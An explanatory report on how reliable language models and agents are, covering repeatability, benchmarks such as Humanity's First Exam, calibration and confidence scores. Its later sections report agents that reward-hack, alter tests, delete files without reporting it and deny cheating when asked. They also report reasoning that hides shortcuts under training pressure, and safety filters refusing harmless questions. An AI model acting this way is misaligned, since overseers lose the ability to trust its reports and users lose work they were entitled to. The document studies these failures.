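Even a perfectly repeatable model gives the same answer only to the same input, and users see just part of that input. The rest, according to Hydari and Iqbal, may include hidden instructions from the developer, stored memories of earlier conversations, retrieved documents, and descriptions of available tools. Two nurses who type the same question may get different answers because one of them told the chatbot last month that she works in pediatrics. If the system searches the web, a change to a page it retrieves can also change the answer.

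The company may also update the model's weights, the hidden instructions or the server software without changing the product's name, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. So a law firm's test of a chatbot in March may not apply to the version it uses in June. If an answer changes, the firm can't tell from the answer alone whether chance, an update or a different search result was responsible.

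Rewording a question also changes the input. "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" and "Is ibuprofen safe with this?" mean much the same to a patient, but they are different sequences of tokens, so the model computes different probabilities for its reply. The model may well give the same advice both times, but its design doesn't guarantee that. Tests of reliability often include reworded questions for this reason.

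The order of material can also change the answer. A model processes five witness statements as one long sequence, so reversing their order changes its input. A lawyer would not expect a summary of the evidence to depend on which statement came first, so may never think to try another order.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Setting the temperature to zero makes a language model choose the most probable token at each step, but it adds no knowledge to the model. People sometimes use this setting in the hope of getting more accurate answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that one model answered 200 mathematics problems twice with caching off and repeated itself exactly on all of them. It got 183 right and gave the same wrong answer both times on each of the other 17.

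Temperature zero can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 52% probability to "yes" and 48% to "no" when someone asks whether a contract clause is enforceable. At temperature zero it will almost always answer "yes" and look certain. At a temperature of 1 it will answer "no" in nearly half the runs, so anyone who asks several times will see that the answer is uncertain.

Disagreement between runs is useful evidence of error. If a question has one right answer and two runs conflict, at least one run is wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so even a user who knew nothing about him could have seen that at least two were wrong.

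Agreement is harder to interpret. An answer that repeats across runs is unlikely to be a rare accident of sampling, but how much more the agreement shows depends on why the model makes mistakes. When a model has no information and guesses, as with an obscure birthday, its guesses tend to vary, so agreement is evidence that the answer is correct. But if the model has learned a mistake that many people make in writing, it may repeat it in every run.

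Counting agreeing runs as independent opinions can therefore be badly misleading. If three doctors each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of one another, all three will be wrong on about 1 case in 1,000. If a model consistently gets the same 10% of cases wrong, three runs will all be wrong on 100 cases in 1,000. Real doctors aren't fully independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks, but three runs of one model share all their training and weights.

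Running the same model again therefore gives a weak second opinion. It is weaker still in the same conversation, because the first answer is part of the text the model continues from. A different model is a better choice, although it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Repeated runs can help find doubtful answers, but confirming an answer requires a source, a test or an independent judgement.

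### Records, audits and testing

An organization that may have to justify a decision can't count on regenerating the model's advice behind it. *Same Request, Different Answer* concludes that a server with caching enabled can't by itself provide repeatable output for an audit, since the same input may produce different output. A hospital or bank therefore needs to save the output at the time, along with any changes the person then made, because the question and the model's name aren't enough to reliably recover the advice.

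If a pharmacist reports that a chatbot gave a dangerous dose, and an investigator asks the same question and gets a safe one, the pharmacist may still have read the screen correctly. The server may have been in a different state, or the software may have drawn a different token. If the investigator does get the same error, that doesn't explain what caused it.

Explaining an error requires a fuller record. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the complete input the system assembled, the model's output, each tool call and its result, and any retries or safety checks. *Same Request, Different Answer* adds the server software and its version, the number format of the weights, and the caching settings. Customers of a hosted chatbot may not be able to see all of these, in which case they can save the model's answer but can't fully reconstruct why it was produced.

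Repeatable modes are useful for testing prompts, even if they are too slow for everyday use. When an engineer changes one instruction and holds everything else fixed, any difference in the output must come from that change. Without a repeatable mode, a difference between the outputs of two prompts on a busy server may come from other people's traffic.

Testing a system once before adopting it is also unsafe. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question in one run out of 50, ten trial runs will miss the fault 82% of the time. Hydari and Iqbal advise measuring success rates and types of failure over many runs when a system's output is expected to vary. Those runs should use the temperature, search tools and hidden instructions that staff will have, because a test at temperature zero would show only one of the answers they might receive.

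## How reliable are the best current models?

In 2026, mathematicians and AI companies used language models to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and to prove the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Yet current models from several companies failed a question about a picture of coffee mugs, which asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes this question in its test of how often models fail at things they can usually do.

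### Right once or right every time

To measure reliability, researchers run a model several times on the same question. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs is right, or pass^k, the probability that all *k* are right. When *k* is 1, both equal the model's accuracy on a single try.

Suppose a model answers a question six times and is right five times. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Any four of the six runs include at least three right ones, so pass@4 is 100%. But all four are right only if the wrong run is one of the two left out, which happens a third of the time, so pass^4 is 33%. For *n* runs of which *c* are right, the formulas are:

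pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In the example, pass^4 is 5/15.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the better guide when answers can be checked easily and reliably. A mathematician whose computer can check every proof needs only one good proof in a hundred attempts. A hospital that uses a model to sort referral letters by urgency has no such checker and needs every letter sorted correctly, so it should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

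### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google began with absurd AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They used these to identify basic skills, such as counting objects or following a sequence of moves, and wrote new questions that each test one skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look ridiculous. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four runs.

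The researchers then wrote variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They kept only variants that at least one of seven models had failed. This gave 315 families of related questions.

Four people tried the original question in each family without calculators or web search. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original question, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image.

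Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in a row. These are the results for the top five models and three others, each at the highest reasoning setting tested:

| Model | One try | One question, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
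| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Small differences between models on a single try became large on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Some of that gap comes from safety filters that blocked harmless questions. Without those refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on whole families.

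Reliability also depends on the reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 74.3% of families at its low setting, compared with 92.4% in the headline result, so people who use a faster, cheaper setting may get a less reliable model.

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between runs. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly in at least one of four runs and 97.5% correctly in all four, so it missed about 2% of questions in every run. Asking it again would expose very few of those errors.

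Asking a different model may not help much either. When several models had trouble with a family of related questions, they tended to fail the same one. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 runs on it were wrong. The other three questions in that family had only 11 wrong runs combined.

About 73% of wrong answers involved vision. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because another language model classified the errors, but a second model's classifications gave a similar vision share (72%). Models tended to do best on the types of question that people found hardest, and vice versa.

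Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. An accountant who has a model read figures from a photographed chart should therefore check the figures against the chart as well as checking the sums.

### What the exam can't tell us

The people who tried the original questions got 90.8% right on those in the final test. The best models score higher, but the comparison is unfair to both groups. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved, so the human score could not have fallen below 75%. On all 315 original questions, it was 80.3%. The researchers had also chosen the questions because models got them wrong, which puts models at a disadvantage.

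Each person answered each question only once, so the exam also has no human score for getting 16 answers right in a row. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right each time, whose errors were independent, would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The exam shows that models sometimes fail easy questions, but it doesn't show that people are more dependable.

Error rates on Humanity's First Exam don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers filtered its questions to keep ones that models got wrong. If a model always gets 9,900 of 10,000 simple questions right and gets half of the other 100 wrong, its error rate is 0.5%, but on a test made only from those 100 questions it would be 50%. The exam is a less extreme case, partly because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the filter mostly caught the mistakes of older models.

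Ordinary work can also be harder than the exam. A lawyer may give a model 80 pages with a missing schedule and ask a question that has no short answer. So the error rate in a given job could be higher or lower than the exam's, and testing the model on a sample of that job is the way to find out.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Agents carry out tasks with many steps, so they can fail in more ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long needed to know more about a machine than its average performance.

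| Dimension | What it means for an agent | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gets the same result by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | It copes with changes that should not matter | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Its confidence indicates whether it succeeded | Asked it to rate its confidence after each task |
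| Safety | It seldom breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | Had a language model look for violations and rate their severity |

The researchers took tasks from two existing tests. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that involve browsing the web and handling files. They also used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because they contained errors.

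The February 2026 version of the study covered 14 models. *New Paper*, a post announcing it, reported "only modest reliability gains" from nearly two years of rapid progress in capability. The updated version covers 15 models, ranging from early 2024 models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reaches much the same conclusion. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

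Progress was uneven. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. But on GAIA they got no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had completed correctly. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The agents also remained inconsistent. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists accuracy of 62.8% and 79.5% on two benchmarks, with consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 out of 1.

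The definition of consistency explains part of this lag. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04, but five failures also give 1. So if an old agent always failed a task and a new one succeeds four times out of five, the score falls from 1 to 0.36 even though the new agent is more useful.

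Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated consistency from accuracy. If an agent always fails on the same 40% of refund requests, an airline's staff can learn to handle those themselves, but they can't do this if every request has a 40% chance of failure. Agents can make fewer mistakes than before even if their consistency score stays flat.

The November 2026 results look more encouraging. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of families completed rose from 83.4% with GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% with Claude Fable 5.2. Higher scores do require correct answers, and these show clear gains between versions, at least on short, easy questions. They don't show whether agents have improved as much on long tasks.

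### Small errors over many steps

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes a 100-step task much more likely to succeed, even though the improvement looks minor on a single question. This is one reason a model that seems almost perfect in conversation can be unreliable as an agent.

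However, errors are often not independent. If they were, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a 70% chance of getting 16 out of 16 answers right. It instead completed 92.4% of families, because its wrong answers were concentrated on the same few questions. For a given average accuracy, clustered errors leave more tasks with no errors.

Errors on different questions were much closer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of the four-question families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures within a family had been unrelated. The steps of a real task usually differ, so the table may be a reasonable first guess for an agent that never checks its work.

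An agent that checks its work can do far better. The 37% is the chance of making no mistakes in 100 steps, but a programming agent can make mistakes, run its tests and fix them. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises to 90%. Without such checks, an early mistake can affect later steps. An agent that misreads a patient's weight at step 3 may get every later dose wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct.

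### Why models rarely answer "I don't know"

Users could avoid many of these errors if models declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. But Kalai and colleagues found that most tests reward guessing.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score losing 1 point per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55 | 45 |

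A developer who trains models to do well on ordinary tests will prefer model A, although it states four times as many falsehoods. A lawyer would probably prefer model B. A hallucination rate means little by itself, because a model can lower its rate by refusing most questions. A buyer also needs to know how many questions the model answered correctly and how many it declined.

Humanity's First Exam also gives no credit for abstaining. Its results show that current models seldom abstain when they fail a question. Of the 5,823 failed runs across all 18 models, 95% were wrong answers and 3% were refusals. The refusals came from safety filters and were not admissions of ignorance. Only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal.

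The share of runs with wrong answers ranged from 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 31.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 5.9%. Most of the errors were misreadings of pictures, so these figures are not hallucination rates for factual questions. But in 8% of wrong runs, the error resembled a hallucination because the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition.

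People do this as well. Asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human participants named a real treaty.

Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so these figures can't show whether a hedge signals a likely error or is just the model's usual style.

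### Agents that cheat and report success

An agent can also fail by reward hacking, which means satisfying whatever judges its work without doing the work properly. For example, an agent whose code keeps failing a test might change the test. This is worse for the user than an ordinary failure because the result looks like a success.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

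The results differ greatly between models, and they don't follow the ranking on Humanity's First Exam:

| Model | Families completed in Humanity's First Exam | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 4.1% |
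| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon was far better than Claude Opus 5.5 at easy questions but cheated about twice as often. That difference in cheating may be partly chance, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest. Its scenarios, like Kelly and colleagues' questions, are not a random sample of ordinary work.

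Cheating may be related to making things up. *why do models task game*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, reports that models that cheat more when working as agents also invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency. It also reports that the reasoning a model writes before misreporting its work often contains no plan to deceive, so a supervisor who reads that reasoning may find nothing suspicious.

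Cheating is another error that agents don't make independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

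Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

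## Can a reader, or the model itself, tell when an answer is wrong?

A reader who doesn't look anything up can judge a model's answer only by its text. The software also has the probability that the network computes for each token it writes. Researchers have compared how well readers and models identify wrong answers, using separate measures of calibration and discrimination.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

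The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, confₘ is their average confidence and accₘ is the share that are right. A perfectly calibrated source scores 0. Take a model that gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

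| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The calibration error is 0.14, so the stated confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. Under the scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and takes away nine for a wrong one, a user who accepts the 60 answers at 90% confidence expects to break even. But only 42 of those answers are right and 18 are wrong, so the user gains 42 points and loses 162, a net loss of 120.

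The measure for discrimination is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (*R* × *W*)

*R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers. An AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the table has 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which makes 2,304 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 756 pairs and ties in 1,152. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.58.

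A source that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0, but its AUC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. A lawyer with time to check 10 of its 100 answers might as well pick them at random, and would find one of the 10 errors on average.

Another source might give 60% confidence to each of its 90 right answers and 50% to each of its 10 wrong ones. Its calibration error is very poor at 0.41, but its AUC is 1, and the lawyer could find all ten errors by checking the ten least confident answers. Discrimination therefore matters most for choosing which answers to check, while calibration matters for deciding whether an answer is safe enough to use unchecked.

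### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both properties in 301 people in the US. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

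In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model | Questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Those probabilities contained useful information about errors that didn't reach the readers.

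Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and people used to better answers had some reason to expect more. But this doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

All three models are now old, and newer ones make fewer errors. The experiment doesn't show whether readers are better or worse at spotting the errors that remain.

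In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. The 179 participants trusted an answer more when it sounded surer and when it was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

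The researchers then simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only on answers with a low probability. To do this, they kept only the ratings in which a participant happened to have seen the matching wording. Both gaps between readers and models narrowed in those ratings. This is encouraging, but no participant used a system that worked this way, so trials of real confidence displays are a better test.

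Matched wording also didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which one was correct. Outside an experiment, a reader warned about a doubtful answer can consult a source or a specialist.

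Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did not do significantly better (0.600 against 0.579 for GPT-3.5). A cardiologist may do much better with answers about cardiology, but the study can't establish this because few of its participants were experts.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities justify. People who rate answers during training may prefer detailed, confident ones. And once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The study didn't test either explanation.

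### Four ways to get a confidence score

**Token probabilities** take almost no extra computation, because the software has already calculated them. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. But most chatbot users never see these numbers, and even researchers may get only some of them. When Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

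A model's token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them, so each looks less certain than the diagnosis is. Written reasoning can instead make an answer look too certain. Once a model has written "so the answer should be C", it gives the letter C a probability close to 1, however bad the reasoning was.

For open-ended questions, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". Steyvers and colleagues did this for the trivia questions. This method requires one more request and still requires access to the probabilities.

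Asking the model for a percentage takes little effort and works with any chatbot. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that the stated percentage was often slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities for the three models where the two could be compared. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that a model learns how people express confidence without learning how often they are right.

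Models' stated confidence does look like an imitation of people's. Michael and colleagues found that chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, whereas fewer than 1% of token probabilities were that round. But such a number can still be informative if it tends to be higher for right answers. Training can strengthen that link. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a model trained to state its confidence gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers. The paper also found that the network already contained the relevant information before this training.

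**Agreement across samples** means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. This works on any model and needs no extra training data, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. Comparing only the answers' words can also mislead, because two correct answers may have few words in common.

**Semantic entropy** solves that problem by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

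*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of samples with meaning *k*. Suppose a nurse asks ten times how long before surgery a patient should stop taking a drug. If all ten replies mean five days, however they are worded, the entropy is 0. If five replies mean five days, three mean seven and two mean two, it is 1.03. If all ten replies had different meanings, it would be 2.30.

The method needs all the repeated samples, plus another program to judge which replies mean the same thing. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) also notes that a high score doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or from something else.

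A substitute that needs less computation is a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict errors from the model's internal activity as it produces a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy this way. Only someone with access to that internal activity can use a probe.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

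Agreement and semantic entropy both treat variation as the sign of an error, so they miss an error that never varies. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied. These are the AUC scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on science questions:

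| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking "true or false?" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across all four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. It was bound to fail on repeated errors, because the researchers defined them as errors whose meaning never changes. A score below 0.5 means the method rated wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones, which can happen because right answers sometimes vary a little. The other methods also scored lower on repeated errors, which is more informative because it shows that these errors look more like correct answers even in the network's internal activity.

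It also helped the probes in the table that they were trained on the same kind of question they were tested on. A probe trained on trivia scored only 0.73 on the repeated science errors.

Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many or slightly more errors that repeated. Asking the same question again may therefore miss a larger share of a better model's errors. The models they tested are from 2024, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam fit the pattern, since it got nearly all of its missed questions wrong in every run.

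A second model can help, because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, though this figure leaves out questions where Llama made the error only some of the time. On Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, models tended to get the same questions wrong. A second model may be a better check on a fact about chemistry than on the position of an object in a picture.

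### How good is stated confidence?

Most users can get a confidence score only by asking for one. In a preregistered study, for which they published their plan of analysis in advance, Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That average hides large differences between models and tasks:

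| Model | Task | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Law-school logic puzzles | 36% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Law-school logic puzzles | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rating supplied answers | 52% | 96% |
| o3 | Rating supplied answers | 52% | 54% |
| o3 | Reading comprehension | 98% | 76% |

In the rating task, the researchers showed each model a set of answers, about half of them false, and presented them as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 reported almost complete confidence on average, while o3's ratings were close to accurate. The logic results come from only 86 puzzles.

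The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the task. The model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US government life tables supply the real probability.

On the hardest version (within one year), the models reported 34.2% confidence, but their actual chance of success was 9.6%. On the easiest (within 20 years), they reported 80.5% confidence, but their actual chance was 92.0%. So they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest. From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual chance of success rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

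People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The model's confidence is most inflated on difficult questions, where a warning would help the user most.

The reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Some of them may simply have memorized the life tables. The researchers had another language model check for this, and it found strong evidence in 22% of all responses and in about 71% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect remained when they kept only responses with no signs of memorization. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", so the results leave out some cases where a model expressed doubt.

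Those 11 models came out in 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including a few newer ones. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without special information, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models are graded by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

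Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person provides limited evidence for a comparison. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, at 0.367.

The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so a score a little above 0.1875 doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser. A perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's higher score does prove poor calibration. The researchers also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. Its score equals Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, so this is weak evidence that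 a more accurate model can be less well calibrated.

The best results are encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when it was more confident. On the unanswerable questions, the strong models mostly gave a confidence of 25%, which is the right figure for a pure guess. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence ratings clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of its confident answers were wrong. The two Gemini models belong to the same generation, so users can't assume that a cheaper version of a well-calibrated model is also well calibrated.

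Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam does, but it didn't ask the models how confident they were, and they rarely volunteered doubt when wrong. A user who wants to know how sure a model is will probably have to ask. Rabanser and colleagues' results for agents suggest that the reply may be less useful on long tasks.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's intermediate steps can help a reader find mistakes, such as a claim that 15% of 240 is 38 instead of 36. But they aren't necessarily a complete record of how the model reached its conclusion, though a reader may take them as one. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for safety researchers, but nothing forces a model to mention everything that influenced its answer.

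Google gave an example in its October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's researchers examined a small training run that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

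Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon or other products. They do show that training can make a model's reasoning look cleaner while its behavior gets worse.

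At the end of that run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning, so reading it would have exposed most of them. An auditor who reads "the totals don't match, so I'll adjust the last figure" has found a real problem, but still has to add up the figures when every step looks sensible.

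## What happened when lawyers and consultants did not check the output?

Lawyers' mistakes with language models are unusually well documented because court filings are public, opponents have a reason to check them, and judges explain their decisions in writing. The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in Manhattan in 2023.

### Mata v. Avianca

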